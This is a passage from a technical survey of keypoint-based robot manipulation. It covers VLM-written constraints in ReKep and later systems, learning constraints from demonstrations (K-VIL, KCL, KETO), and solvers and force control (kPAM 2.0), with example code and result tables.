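The prompt already gives the stages for "pour tea", so GPT-4o only has to find the right numbers in the image and turn the sentences into code. Most of the other test tasks don't appear in the prompt.

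### Two constraints, evaluated

Suppose candidate 0 is on the teapot's handle, 1 is on the tip of its spout, and 2 and 3 are on opposite sides of the rim of a cup 10 cm wide. Two of the constraints for the second stage could look like this, in the format that the prompt requires:

```python
def stage2_subgoal_constraint1(end_effector, keypoints):
    """The spout is 10 cm above the centre of the cup's opening."""
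    opening = (keypoints[2] + keypoints[3]) / 2
    target = opening + np.array([0, 0, 0.10])
    return np.linalg.norm(keypoints[1] - target) - 0.01

def stage2_path_constraint1(end_effector, keypoints):
    """The teapot stays upright."""
    v = keypoints[1] - keypoints[0]
    return abs(v[2]) / np.linalg.norm(v) - 0.1
```

The first function returns the spout's distance from its target, minus a tolerance of 1 cm. The second uses the line from the handle to the spout, which is level when this teapot stands upright. It returns the sine of the line's angle to the horizontal, minus a tolerance of 0.1, which allows a tilt of almost 6°.

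If the rim points are at (0.55, 0, 0.10) and (0.65, 0, 0.10), in metres, the centre of the opening is at (0.60, 0, 0.10) and the spout's target is at (0.60, 0, 0.20).

| Teapot | Handle | Spout | Spout above cup | Upright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just lifted | (0, −0.30, 0.20) | (0.20, −0.30, 0.20) | 0.49 | −0.10 |
| Over the cup | (0.40, 0, 0.20) | (0.60, 0, 0.20) | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Over the cup, tilted | (0.44, 0, 0.32) | (0.60, 0, 0.20) | −0.01 | 0.50 |

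In the first row, the teapot is upright but its spout is 50 cm from the target. In the second row, both constraints hold, so the stage is complete. The third row violates the path constraint because the line from handle to spout slopes down at 37°. Pouring requires such a slope, so this constraint must stop applying when the third stage begins.

The second function doesn't quite do what its description says. If the teapot rolls sideways about the line from its handle to its spout, neither point moves, so the function still returns −0.10 while the tea runs out under the lid. Adding a third point on the lid, with a condition that keeps it above the line, would fix this. But on a teapot 12 cm long, a point on the lid could easily be within 8 cm of both other points, so the merging step may already have removed it.

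### Why the model writes arithmetic

GPT-4o writes `keypoints[1]` without receiving the coordinates in the table, and a tracker supplies the position of point 1 whenever the solver evaluates the function. The code therefore stays valid when the cup moves. Huang and colleagues show someone moving the cup away after the robot has tilted the teapot. The robot levels the teapot, realigns it with the cup and tries to pour again.

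Arithmetic over points also means the model doesn't have to write rotations. To specify a tilted teapot as a pose, GPT-4o would have to produce three angles or a rotation matrix in the robot's coordinates. With points, it only has to write that the spout should be lower than the handle, and the solver finds a rotation that achieves this. Three keypoints can determine a full pose, as they did for the mug, so in principle the method loses no precision. In CoPa, GPT-4V did much better at naming relations than at writing target poses, which supports leaving the pose to the solver.

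The model still has to specify some numbers, such as how far the teapot should tilt, and sometimes a direction in the room's coordinates. *ZeroMimic* (2025), which teaches robots skills from web videos, tested ReKep for comparison and found errors of both kinds. ReKep's VLM got the direction in which a drawer slides wrong, and the gripper got stuck. It also specified too little tilt for pouring food from a bowl into a pan. Food in a bowl has to be tilted further than tea before it flows, and the positions of the keypoints don't show this.

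### Generated and human-written constraints

Huang and colleagues tested ReKep on seven real-robot tasks, with ten trials per task. They tested one version in which the foundation models produced everything and another in which people supplied the constraints. The baseline, VoxPoser, also used GPT-4o, with an expanded prompt. The operator judged whether each trial succeeded.

| Task | VoxPoser | ReKep, generated | ReKep, human-written |
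|---|---|---|---|
| Pour tea | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Put a can in the recycling bin | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Tape a box | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Fold a sweater | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Pack shoes in a box | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Fold a blanket with a person | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Total, out of 70 | 7 (10.0%) | 31 (44.3%) | 48 (68.6%) |

Comparing the two ReKep columns can separate specification error, where the robot pursues the wrong goal, from execution error, where it fails to reach the right one. The robot failed 22 times with the human-written constraints, and if those constraints were all correct, these were all execution errors. It failed 39 times with the generated constraints, so a first estimate is that specification errors caused the 17 additional failures.

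This estimate is probably too low. It counts a trial as an execution error if the robot would have dropped the object even with correct constraints, but the generated constraints may also have been wrong in some of those trials. If the two kinds of error are independent, the chance of success is the chance of a good specification times 0.686. The chance of a good specification is then 0.443 / 0.686 ≈ 0.65, so about one in three specifications was bad.

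Pouring tea has the largest gap, three successes against eight, even though the prompt gives its stages and constraints. Ten trials each is weak evidence, but it suggests that the system had more trouble finding the right points than working out how to pour tea.

Huang and colleagues also repeated three tasks while a person moved an object once during each trial. With generated constraints, the robot succeeded in 8 of 30 trials (26.7%), down from 14 without the disturbance. With human-written constraints, it succeeded in 14 (46.7%), down from 23. VoxPoser succeeded in 6.7% of the disturbed trials. The drop was larger with human-written constraints, as one would expect if the disturbances mainly cause execution errors. GPT-4o writes its code once, before anything moves, so the disturbances do not change the code.

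Huang and colleagues examined the failures by hand and estimated how often each module was responsible. The tracker caused the most errors, because the arm and the objects kept hiding points from the cameras. Keypoint proposal and the VLM also caused a considerable share, because the proposal step sometimes missed a point the task needed and the VLM sometimes referred to the wrong point. The solver caused fewer, partly because most of the problems it solves have many acceptable solutions.

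### The breakfast tray

In a harder test, two arms had to prepare a breakfast tray in ten stages, which involved laying a cloth in the tray, putting bread on it, pouring tea into a mug, adding the mug and handing the tray to a person. The automatic pipeline could not produce all the keypoints or a complete sequence of constraints, and the tracker could not follow all the points at once. People therefore annotated the points and constraints, and the system located the points again only at the start of each stage. With these changes the robot could do the task reasonably well, though Huang and colleagues give no success rate.

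Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. A model that gets each stage right 90% of the time gets all the stages of a ten-stage task right only about 35% of the time. ReKep also sets the sequence of stages at the start. It can go back a stage, but adding a missing one requires running the keypoint proposal and the VLM again.

### Wrong points, missing stages and missing constraints

If GPT-4o confuses the handle with the spout and writes `keypoints[0]` in the first function above, the robot will carry the teapot's handle to a spot 10 cm above the cup. Later tests suggest that such errors are common. *Robotic Manipulation by Imitating Generated Videos Without Physical Demonstrations* (2025) ran ReKep on four tasks and attributes most of its failures to inaccurate keypoints. When the robot had to lift a lid, no candidate keypoint was on the lid's handle. In a placing task, the candidates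 clustered around the corners of a pan. In the sweeping task, the candidates were mostly well placed and the robot succeeded.

In other cases the right candidate exists but the VLM misreads its number. The code that ReKep generated in *ZeroMimic*'s pouring test refers to points 48 and 49, so the image must have contained at least 50 numbers. Labels can also overlap despite the 8 cm rule, because points that are far apart in 3D can be close together in the image. *EmboAlign* (2026), which uses VLM-written constraints to filter generated videos of a task, attributes 26% of its failures to misread keypoints, mostly because numbers were close together or overlapped. (Its percentages fit a total of 19 failures, which would make this five.) In *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Robust Multi-Robot Manipulation* (2026), keypoint selection was the most common cause among 48 failures, ahead of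 mistakes in the relations between the points.

A missing stage usually stops the robot. ReKep's solver assumes only the points on a grasped object can move, so if the model omits a grasp, no motion can satisfy the later constraints on that object. *IMBench* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning for manipulation, includes a task in which the robot must retrieve an object with a hook. The tested models nearly always identified the hook as relevant (scores of 80–100%), but their plans left out the transition from the hook to the gripper.

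If a constraint is missing, the robot may complete every stage and still fail, as when the teapot rolls sideways with its spout over the cup. In *IMBench*'s peg-insertion task, models scored between 33% and 80%. Their answers included putting the peg into the hole but tended to omit aligning it with the hole first. The models did better, scoring 90–98%, when one obvious action, pushing a plate out of the way, exposed the difficulty. According to *IMBench*, the models describe the procedure of a task instead of reasoning from physical principles. A procedure such as "pick up the peg and insert it" sounds complete even though it omits alignment.

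The main source of error depends on the task. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested a system in which a VLM picks keypoints and plans how they should move, and a learned policy follows the plan. It replaced the VLM's keypoints and plan, one at a time, with human-made ones. With a scripted plan, the robot opened a drawer almost every time, so the VLM's planning had been the problem. For a task with a sponge, hand-picked keypoints helped most. ReKep's comparison can't show which source of error matters more, because it doesn't test human-chosen keypoints with generated relations, or the reverse.

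### Looking at the part again

Many wrong keypoints arise because ReKep merges candidates that are less than 8 cm apart. A 15 cm pestle can have a candidate at each end, but on a 6 cm pestle ReKep merges the two, so the VLM cannot specify which end the robot should hold.

*ReSem3D* (Su, Shang and colleagues, 2025) lets the VLM choose a point in two steps. First, segmentation software divides the image into parts and numbers the centre of each, and GPT-4o picks a part. The software then crops that part, scales it to a standard size and covers it with a numbered grid, and GPT-4o picks a cell. On a pair of tweezers, for example, the second step moves the grasp point from the middle to the tips. Because of the scaling, a small object gets as fine a grid as a large one.

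For open containers, the software does the second step by finding the upper edge, choosing the two points on it whose midpoint is closest to the centre of the outline, and using that midpoint as the target. The target can therefore be in mid-air, in the opening of a vase or a bin.

Su and colleagues tested both systems in simulation on a vase for a flower, a toaster for a slice of bread, and a pestle lying on a mortar. They ran ten trials for each object at each of three sizes.

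| Size of the objects | ReKep | ReSem3D |
|---|---|---|
| 150% | 15 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| 70% | 8 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| 40% | 1 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

ReKep's collapse at the smallest size would be expected from the merging rule. It also had trouble at 150%, where Su and colleagues found that redundant candidates made the right one harder to recognize.

In real-robot tests on twelve household and laboratory tasks, ReSem3D succeeded in 71 of 120 trials, ReKep in 28 and VoxPoser in 18. When a person moved objects during the trials, the successes fell to 54, 16 and 13. The differences between methods can't all be attributed to refinement, because ReSem3D also has a different tracker and controller. The lab tasks were especially hard for ReKep, which succeeded in 9 of 60 trials without disturbance. Depth cameras measure transparent beakers poorly, so a point placed correctly in the image can still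 have the wrong 3D position.

The comparison with VoxPoser is a reason to treat all of these rankings as provisional. VoxPoser did far worse than ReKep in Huang and colleagues' trials, but in Su and colleagues' ten simulated tasks it succeeded 30 times out of 100, while ReKep succeeded 23 times. Su and colleagues explain that VoxPoser aims for the centre of an object, which works for a napkin or a reagent bottle but fails for a light switch. Adding a few more objects like bottles to the test set can therefore change the ranking.

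ReSem3D's remaining failures are still split about evenly between specification and execution. Specification errors accounted for 51% (28% from refinement, 16% from the choice of part and 7% from segmentation), and execution errors for 49% (38% from tracking and 11% from the solver). The refinement step raised the success rate but was also the largest source of specification errors, probably because it now handles the hardest decision.

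### Testing the plan in a reconstruction

*Robot-GST* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests each plan in a simulated copy of the scene before the robot moves. This may make a wrong grasp or target point easier to notice, because the simulation shows its consequences. GPT-5 receives an image with labelled objects, proposes the grasp and target points, and divides the task into stages. Other software reconstructs the scene in 3D from several camera views and simulates the planned motion, including how soft objects deform. The robot carries out the plan only if the arm can reach every pose, nothing collides and the simulated outcome meets the goal.

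If the robot fails anyway, a script resets the scene and the system makes and tests a new plan. The table gives the success rates on the real robot, with ten trials per task.

| Task | Without replanning | With replanning |
|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a box | 80% | 90% |
| Put a toy sloth in a basket | 40% | 80% |
| Put five toy ducks in a basket | 46% | 70% |
| Average | 55.3% | 80.0% |

Liu and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 44.67%, which is the relative increase. The difference is 24.7 percentage points. (Ten all-or-nothing trials can't give 46%, so the result for the ducks presumably includes partial credit.)

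Some of the gain may come just from trying again. If a second attempt is independent of the first and equally likely to succeed, one retry would raise the three rates to 96%, 64% and 71%, an average of 77%. Only the sloth task clearly exceeded the rate expected from a retry alone. Simulation should also help most on that task, since a limp toy can end up with a leg over the edge of the basket even when its target point was correct.

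The simulator can expose a wrong point or a forgotten grasp, because the simulated task then fails. It exposes a missing constraint only if the test of the final state covers that constraint. For example, if the test checks only whether the toy sloth is in the basket, a plan that drags the sloth through a puddle on the way will pass.

### Newer models

Huang and colleagues expected ReKep to improve as VLMs did, and VLMs do seem to have become better at writing relations. *Using VLM Reasoning to Constrain Task and Motion Planning* (2025) had six models infer constraints for a planner that arranges blocks on a shelf. Each model made 20 runs through four problems, which ranged from four to seven blocks. All but Qwen-3.5-Flash succeeded every time, and with more reasoning the GPT models wrote constraints that led to fewer failed motion plans. But this scene is much simpler than a cluttered kitchen.

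Newer systems also rely less on a fixed set of candidates. In RoboHarness, the language model chooses its own points by clicking on them and uses ready-made relations instead of writing each formula itself. If a relation doesn't work, for instance because the object slipped, the model can shift the gripper slightly and look again. With Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Qu and colleagues report average scores of 0.87 for picking up trash and 0.69 for putting away Halloween decorations, higher than the scores of the four learned policies in their comparison. For cleaning up plates and food, RoboHarness scored 0.26, lower than the VLA π0.5 at 0.39.

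A newer VLM helps less when the keypoints are too coarse. *SketchMate* (Wang, 2026) adapted ReKep and MOKA to a simulated test in which a robot inserts plugs, pegs and other parts. Both used the same 2026 VLM, planner and controller as Wang's own method. SketchMate inserted 61 of the 69 parts, while ReKep and MOKA inserted none. Such parts typically have a clearance of 0.1 to 0.3 mm and tolerate a rotation error of only a degree or two, whereas ReKep's candidate keypoints come from image patches that cover several millimetres. Neither ReKep nor MOKA was designed for such precise insertion, so the result is little evidence of how well they handle less precise tasks such as pouring tea.

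SketchMate gives the VLM measuring tools. The model points at a hole, and a program fits a circle to the 3D points around the rim and returns the circle's centre and radius in millimetres. From such measurements the model builds a simple sketch of the two parts, including where they meet and along which axis. The robot can store the sketch and reuse it when the same parts appear in new places. On 32 new placements of eight tasks, the robot made 30 successful insertions using stored sketches, as many as when the VLM started afresh each time.

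Even with these tools, the VLM often matched a plug to the correct opening but misidentified the plug's orientation, for instance which side of a USB plug holds the tongue. More precise measurements can't correct this, because the VLM chooses what to measure. SketchMate therefore doesn't rely on the VLM for orientation. After grasping the plug, the robot holds it over a second camera, photographs the socket from close up, and searches for the rotation at which the two shapes fit together.

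## Learning keypoints and constraints from demonstrations and trials

A person can demonstrate pouring tea on camera without being able to write a constraint for it. Several systems infer constraints from a handful of such demonstrations. Others learn where to place keypoints from a robot's own successes and failures.

### What stays the same

The simplest approach is to look for what stays the same across demonstrations. In an invented example, a person holds three pens, one after another, upright above a holder, and software measures each pen's final position relative to the centre of the opening.

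| Demonstration | Tip to opening | Tail end to opening | Pen's clip faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 cm | 17.0 cm | The person |
| 2 | 2.1 cm | 22.1 cm | The person |
| 3 | 1.9 cm | 13.9 cm | The person |

The tip's distance has a standard deviation of 0.1 cm, compared with 4.1 cm for the tail end's. The tip's position evidently matters, while the tail end's distance varies only because the pens have different lengths. But all three tail ends are directly above the opening, so they vary only in height. These positions fit two constraints that a pen of any length can satisfy: the tip must be at a point 2 cm above the opening, and the tail end must be on the vertical line through that point.

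*K-VIL* (Gao, Tao and colleagues, 2023; a different Gao from kPAM's) applies this principle to videos of people. It covers each object with about 300 candidate points and uses Dense Object Nets to find the same points in every video. The object that moves least supplies the frame of reference, and the keypoints come from the objects that move relative to it. For each candidate, K-VIL measures how much the position varies between videos in three perpendicular directions, and divides by the object's size. If the variation is small in all three directions, the candidate has to reach a point. If it is large in one direction, the candidate has to reach a line, and if it is large in two, a plane. K-VIL also fits curves and curved surfaces, but only when it has more than ten demonstrations. Neighbouring candidates usually give the same constraint, so K-VIL keeps the one in each group whose position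 varies least.

A single video shows no variation between demonstrations, so K-VIL fixes three points on the moving object, which amounts to a target pose. This limitation showed when a humanoid robot had to hold a stick above the hole in a paper roll. After one demonstration, the robot succeeded in 62% of trials, and an extra-long stick hit the roll. After three demonstrations with sticks of different lengths, K-VIL had learned a point for the tip and a line for the rest of the stick, and the robot succeeded in 95% of trials. Gao and colleagues tuned the thresholds for "small" and "large" variation separately for each task, so the method isn't fully automatic.

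### Points that end up in the same place in the picture

*RoboTAP* (Vecerik, Doersch and colleagues, 2023) uses a camera on the robot's wrist and doesn't measure depth. A person guides the arm through the task three to six times, and each demonstration of picking up and placing an object takes about 30 seconds. Software splits the recordings into stages wherever the gripper opens, closes or makes contact, and a tracker follows many points through all the recordings.

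In each stage, the software looks for points that start in different places but end at the same place in the image. When the robot reaches for an apple, for example, the apple ends up between the fingers. The fingers also stay in the same place in the image because they move with the camera, so the software discards points that never move. It groups points that move together, usually those on one object, and selects the group with the most remaining points. To repeat the task, the robot finds these points in the new scene and moves its gripper until they reach their recorded places in the image.

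RoboTAP could glue two wooden blocks together and fit four shapes into a puzzle board. Vecerik and colleagues give no success rates for their nine tasks, but say that most worked reliably when the system's assumptions held. Stacking Lego bricks and stacking four objects did not work reliably. They measured precision by having the robot put a gear on a target 30 times in each of three places. Errors were under 4 mm when the target lay between the demonstrated positions, and under 1 cm when it was farther away or rotated by 90°.

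The goal here is a set of image positions and doesn't specify which relations matter. The method can fail if the gripper hides the points, if the objects look too small from far away, or if a tomato lies near the apple. The robot can also hit other objects, because the learned goal doesn't include them.

### What a detour reveals

Keeping clear of obstacles is hard to learn just by looking for quantities that stay constant in a demonstration, because the distance to an obstacle changes throughout a movement. Suppose someone carries a mug across a table and curves around a vase in the way, bringing the mug no closer than 20 cm to it. If the person took the shortest permitted path, the required clearance must be 20 cm, since a 25 cm requirement would have ruled out this path and a 15 cm requirement would have allowed a shorter one.

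*Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a method called Keypoint Constraint Learning (KCL). KCL assumes that each demonstration is approximately optimal, meaning that no small change would lower its cost without breaking a constraint. The cost J is the sum of the squared distances that the keypoints move between consecutive frames, with a weight for each keypoint.

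With this cost, the best path behaves like a stretched rubber band. The band tries to pull itself straight, and an obstacle pushes back where the two touch. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the optimum of most constrained problems, describe that balance. For a single constraint g ≤ 0 that pushes back with strength λ, they are

g ≤ 0, λ ≥ 0, λg = 0, ∇J + λ∇g = 0.

The path satisfies the constraint, and the constraint can push the path only away from the forbidden region. It pushes only where the path is exactly at the limit, since either λ or g must be zero. The last condition makes the push cancel the band's pull.

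Planners normally compute a path from known constraints, but KCL starts with the path and computes the constraints' thresholds and forces. The full equations also include a neural network's prediction of how the keypoints respond to the robot's commands. Because people don't move optimally and trackers make errors, the forces never cancel exactly, so KCL looks for the thresholds that leave the smallest imbalance.

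KCL has two main families of constraints. The first keeps a keypoint p away from the centre c of an object's visible region:

ρ − ‖p − c‖² ≤ 0.

For the vase, the learned threshold would be ρ = 0.2² = 0.04 m². The second limits the direction of the line v between two keypoints, relative to a fixed axis e of the room:

σ − (⟨v, e⟩ / ‖v‖)² ≤ 0.

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between v and e, so a cup that may tilt by up to 30° has σ = cos² 30° = 0.75. Because the cosine is squared, an upside-down cup also satisfies the constraint. This doesn't matter if the constraint holds throughout the movement, because a cup that starts upright can't turn over without passing through horizontal, where the cosine is 0.

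People supply more of the structure for tasks with several stages. For a pouring task, Qiu and colleagues specified that the cup should stay within some angle of upright in the first and last stages, and within some horizontal distance of the container in between. The software found the angles, the distances and the times when the stages changed.

### How accurate the learned constraints are

Qiu and colleagues also prove bounds on how far errors can shift the thresholds. For a distance constraint, the possible error in ρ grows with the tracking error and with the clearance itself. For an orientation constraint, the possible error depends on the tracking error relative to the distance between the two keypoints, so two keypoints close together give an unreliable direction. Both bounds also include a term for errors in the predicted motion.

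In a test with a rope, tracking errors of up to 5 mm shifted a learned clearance of 38 cm by about 1 mm, while the tracking part of the bound allowed a shift of about 1 cm. But the proof assumes that the errors don't change which constraints restrict the path, so the bound limits the error in a learned number but doesn't rule out learning the wrong constraint.

In the simulated tests, a small car had to drive around an obstacle, an arm had to carry a cup past one without tilting it more than 30°, and two arms had to pull a rope around one. The table compares KCL with K-VIL, ReKep and MBIRL, which learns a cost from demonstrations but no constraints. There were 1,000 trials per method for the car and the cup, and 100 for the rope, which K-VIL doesn't handle.

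| Task and measure | KCL | K-VIL | ReKep | MBIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: kept to the demonstrated limits | 100% | 18.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Car: avoided the obstacle | 100% | 99.7% | 60.8% | 7.0% |
| Cup: kept to the demonstrated limits | 100% | 63.5% | 64.9% | 0.3% |
| Cup: avoided the obstacle | 100% | 97.1% | 97.7% | 2.1% |
| Rope: kept to the demonstrated limits | 95% | – | 19% | 38% |
| Rope: avoided the obstacle | 92% | – | 24% | 82% |

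The rows about demonstrated limits favour KCL, because inferring those limits is what it does. K-VIL usually drove the car closer to the obstacle than the demonstrator had, but almost never hit it. In the rope task, KCL's lead over ReKep is large on both measures. (MBIRL's 82% there means little, since it never reached the goal.)

On real robots, KCL also learned to pour and to place a hammer on a shelf from videos of people. All 26 hardware runs across five tasks reached the goal and satisfied the constraints. This is encouraging, but 26 runs are too few to rule out a failure rate of about one in ten, and Qiu and colleagues report no hardware runs of the other methods. Errors in the learned clearances ranged from 0.4 to 4.5 cm, which would matter more in a crowded cupboard than on an open table.

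### Learning from success and failure

A robot can also learn without a demonstrator if it can try the task and find out whether it succeeded. In *KETO*, Qin, Fang and colleagues (2019) did this in simulation for three tool-use tasks: hammering in a peg-like nail, pushing a row of objects, and poking an object inside a narrow tunnel.

KETO describes a tool by three keypoints: where to grip it, which part should touch the target, and a third point that sets the direction of the force. It learns where these keypoints are on each tool, but people supply the target position, the force direction, and the rule for aligning the keypoints with them.

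Qin and colleagues train two neural networks to choose three points on a tool. The first takes a 3D scan of the tool and proposes 256 sets of points, and the second predicts which set is most likely to succeed. The robot tries that set in simulation, and the simulator records success or failure. The first network learns to propose sets like the successful ones, while the second learns from both successes and failures. Because random points would rarely work, training starts with points chosen by a handwritten rule. The researchers collected about 100,000 examples per task.

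KETO succeeded more often on new tools than the handwritten rule, copying the points from the most similar training tool, or a network that predicted actions directly. It also chose different points on the same object for different tasks, such as a thin part for reaching into the tunnel. The points looked sensible on scans of real tools, but the quantitative tests were all in simulation.

Failed trials provide information that demonstrations rarely do. A successful trial with an unusual grip also shows that the usual grip isn't required for hammering. But the training label records only whether the grip was secure and the stated outcome was achieved, so a swing that drives in the nail but would crack the workbench still counts as a success.

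### Too few demonstrations

The clip faced the person in all three pen demonstrations. A method that infers constraints from whatever stays constant could learn this as a requirement, and the demonstrations contain no evidence that it isn't one.

K-VIL made a mistake of this kind when people showed it how to press the button on a kettle. After three demonstrations, it had correctly learned that the fingertip must reach the button, but had wrongly learned that another point on the hand must lie on a particular line. The robot couldn't reach that hand position and failed every trial. A fourth demonstration, with a different hand position, removed the extra constraint. The same thing happened with pulling a tissue from a box.

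| Task | 1 demonstration | 3 | 4 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0% | 0% | 90% | – |
| Pull out a tissue | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Pour water | 95% | 87% | 94% | 100% |

Each rate reportedly comes from 20 trials, although 87% and 94% of 20 aren't whole numbers. Pouring went slightly worse after three demonstrations than after one. From some starting positions, an unnecessary line constraint made the robot rotate the kettle the wrong way.

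Such coincidences should be common. Suppose a task has ten irrelevant details, and each takes one of two values at random. The chance that at least one is the same every time is 94% with three demonstrations, 48% with five and 2% with ten. This assumes that the details do vary, but a right-handed person will probably hold the pen in the right hand all ten times.

Gao and colleagues therefore stress the variety of demonstrations as well as their number. When they demonstrated hanging a hat on a single rack, any frame of reference on that rack fitted the data equally well. After they added a rack with a longer or shorter arm, only frames near where the hat touches the rack still fitted. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, make a similar argument about safety rules. They observe that constraint learning tends to forbid everything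 the expert didn't do, and counter this by using demonstrations of different tasks. A kitchen robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table, so what the tasks have in common is a better guide to the rule than either task alone.

KCL mainly guards against unnecessary constraints by pruning. It discards every candidate constraint that never affected a demonstrated path. It then loosens each remaining threshold slightly and solves the problem again. If the result explains the demonstrations almost as well, it discards that constraint too. It would probably discard a constraint on the pen's clip, unless the person had made an extra movement to turn it.

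Pruning can also remove real requirements that no demonstration tested. If a laptop stands half a metre from the mug's path, nothing in the path shows that the mug should keep away from it. KCL would drop that constraint, and in another scene the shortest path might lead over the keyboard. KCL also cannot identify the reason for a detour, so a person who swings wide of the vase out of habit teaches the robot an unnecessarily large clearance.

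The data can also leave two explanations nearly tied. In a simulated knot-tying task, KCL chose the correct sequence of stages from three candidates, but the runner-up's imbalance was less than 1% larger. Noisier data might easily have reversed the ranking. When the uncertainty is about contact, a robot can sometimes resolve it by pushing on the object.

An accidental constraint does less damage if it doesn't control the robot. *Shades of Success* (2026) uses constraints learned from demonstrations to judge how well another planner or policy carries out a task. A rule about the pen's clip would lower the score of a good attempt, but it wouldn't stop the robot from putting the pen in the holder.

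Qiu and colleagues argue that learning from demonstrations avoids a VLM's hallucinations by grounding constraints in what an expert did. It does ground them, but an expert's habits can also mislead a robot. A VLM seems unlikely to produce a false rule about a pen's clip, since its training data includes a lot of text about pens. It is more likely to get a number wrong, as when ReKep's VLM specified too little tilt for pouring food from a bowl. A demonstration supplies that number directly.

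A rule about the clip would also be easier to spot in ReKep's code than in the visual descriptor and fitted shape that K-VIL stores. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that K-VIL's keypoints need not have a clear meaning, so a person may discover the extra rule only when the robot fails.

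## From constraints to robot motion

A constraint such as "the spout is 10 cm above the cup" describes a scene, but a robot arm takes commands for its joints. To turn the constraint into commands, software has to predict how the keypoints will move when the robot does. That prediction can come from rigid geometry, a trained model, a simulator or a generated video, each with its own assumptions.

### ReKep's solver

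In ReKep, the unknown is the gripper's pose. Suppose the robot already holds the teapot and has to bring its spout over the cup. The solver first decides where the gripper should be at the end of the stage, which Huang and colleagues call the sub-goal problem:

minimize a(G′) over G′ in SE(3), subject to f(k′) ≤ 0 for every sub-goal constraint f.

G′ is the gripper's final pose, and k′ is the set of positions the keypoints would have at that pose. The penalty a(G′) covers conditions that GPT-4o didn't write down. It rises when the gripper or the teapot comes within 15 cm of an obstacle, when the arm can't reach the pose, and when the pose is far from the current one. It also rises when the solution differs from the previous one, which keeps the arm steady when the camera's measurements fluctuate.

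The next step is the path problem, in which the solver places intermediate poses between the current pose and G′, roughly one for every 20 cm or 45° of movement. It adjusts them until the path constraints hold and the path is short and clear of obstacles. The solver checks the constraints along straight lines between these poses, but the arm follows a smooth curve through them, so the real path can differ slightly from the one the solver checked.

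The first solution takes about a second because the solver samples poses from the whole workspace, then refines the best one in small steps. After that, it solves the problem again about ten times a second, each time refining its last solution without sampling the whole workspace. If someone slides the cup a few centimetres, the new solution is close to the old one and the teapot follows the cup.

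### The rigid-grasp assumption as a formula

To evaluate a constraint for a pose the arm hasn't reached yet, the solver needs the future positions of the keypoints. If G is the gripper's current pose and k a keypoint's current position, ReKep predicts

k′ = G′G⁻¹k

for every keypoint on the grasped object, and k′ = k for all the others. G⁻¹k is the keypoint's position relative to the gripper, and G′ carries it to the new pose. G′G⁻¹ is the same rigid motion that kPAM called T.

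The formula fails if the teapot is heavy and swings in the gripper. With the spout 20 cm from the handle, a 10° swing lowers the spout by about 3.5 cm, while the formula predicts no change. ReKep limits this error by re-solving every tenth of a second from newly measured positions, so the arm can raise the spout again. kPAM couldn't observe the object with its camera after the grasp, so it wouldn't have corrected the same swing.

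The formula fails more completely for a towel, which kPAM's single T could not handle either. ReKep can fold a towel only if its software puts the grasped corner and the corner's target in separate groups, so that the formula moves the corner but not the target.

### Tracking points and going back a stage

ReKep's tracker measures the keypoints' positions 20 times a second. At the start of the task, it averages the DINOv2 descriptors of everything within 2 cm of each keypoint. In each new set of camera images, it finds the 100 best matches to that average, discards those with a similarity below 0.6 and those far from the rest, and computes a position from the remainder. It then averages over ten measurements to reduce jitter. Ten measurements span about half a second, so the tracked position of a cup moving at 10 cm per second should lag about 2 cm behind the cup.

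In every control cycle, the software also checks the path constraints of the current stage. If one is false, it goes back through the earlier stages until it reaches one whose path constraints all hold. For example, if someone takes the teapot out of the gripper while the robot is aligning it, the constraint "robot holding the teapot" becomes false and the software returns to the grasping stage.

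The rule works less well when someone moves the cup during pouring. The constraint "spout directly above the opening" fails, so the software returns to the alignment stage. But alignment requires an upright teapot, and the teapot is tilted, so under the published rule the robot goes back to grasping a teapot it already holds. According to Huang and colleagues, the robot should instead level the teapot and realign it, which would require different constraints or a looser check.

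### Forces at a keypoint

Position targets work poorly for wiping a whiteboard, because an eraser a few millimetres above the board won't erase anything. *kPAM 2.0* (Gao and Tedrake, 2021) therefore defines each robot action as either a velocity or a force and torque at a keypoint.

They also gave each keypoint an orientation by attaching a small coordinate frame to it. For a peg, the frame is at the end that enters the hole. One axis runs along the peg, and another is chosen so that the peg fits when that axis lines up with the matching axis of the hole. Simple placements then don't need kPAM's optimization, since T is just the motion that moves one frame onto its target. But a full target frame also fixes the rotation of a mug about its own axis, which kPAM had usefully left free.

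To produce a force F at a keypoint, the controller computes the joint torques

τ = JᵀF + g,

where the matrix J relates the speeds of the joints to the velocity of the keypoint, and g holds the arm up against gravity. A push of 10 N along a line half a metre from a joint's axis, for example, requires 5 N·m from that joint. When wiping, the controller aims for 10 N against the board and controls position in the other directions.

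For inserting pegs, the controller reads a force sensor and yields to contact. Gao and Tedrake convert the readings to a coordinate frame at the peg's tip, so they don't depend on the peg's length. A sideways force of 2 N at the tip produces a torque of 0.2 N·m at a sensor 10 cm away and 0.4 N·m at one 20 cm away. After the conversion, both cases give 2 N and no torque, so one controller can handle both pegs.

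The table gives successful trials. The second method uses keypoints but executes a fixed motion without feedback, and the third replaces the keypoints with a pose from a fitted template.

| Task | kPAM 2.0 | No feedback | Template pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a whiteboard | 24 of 25 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 25 |
| Insert a printed peg | 33 of 45 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 45 |
| Join LEGO blocks | 23 of 25 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 25 |
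| Plug in a USB drive | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Feedback greatly improved both wiping and the insertion of printed pegs. The pegs had a clearance of 0.2 mm, but the camera located keypoints only to within about 5 mm, so the controller had to find the hole by touch. LEGO blocks are easier to insert because their bevelled edges guide them. An error of 3 mm was too large for inserting a USB drive. The robot took a second, closer picture that reduced the error to about 2 mm, but it still failed nearly half the time, even though people had fixed the drive to the gripper beforehand.

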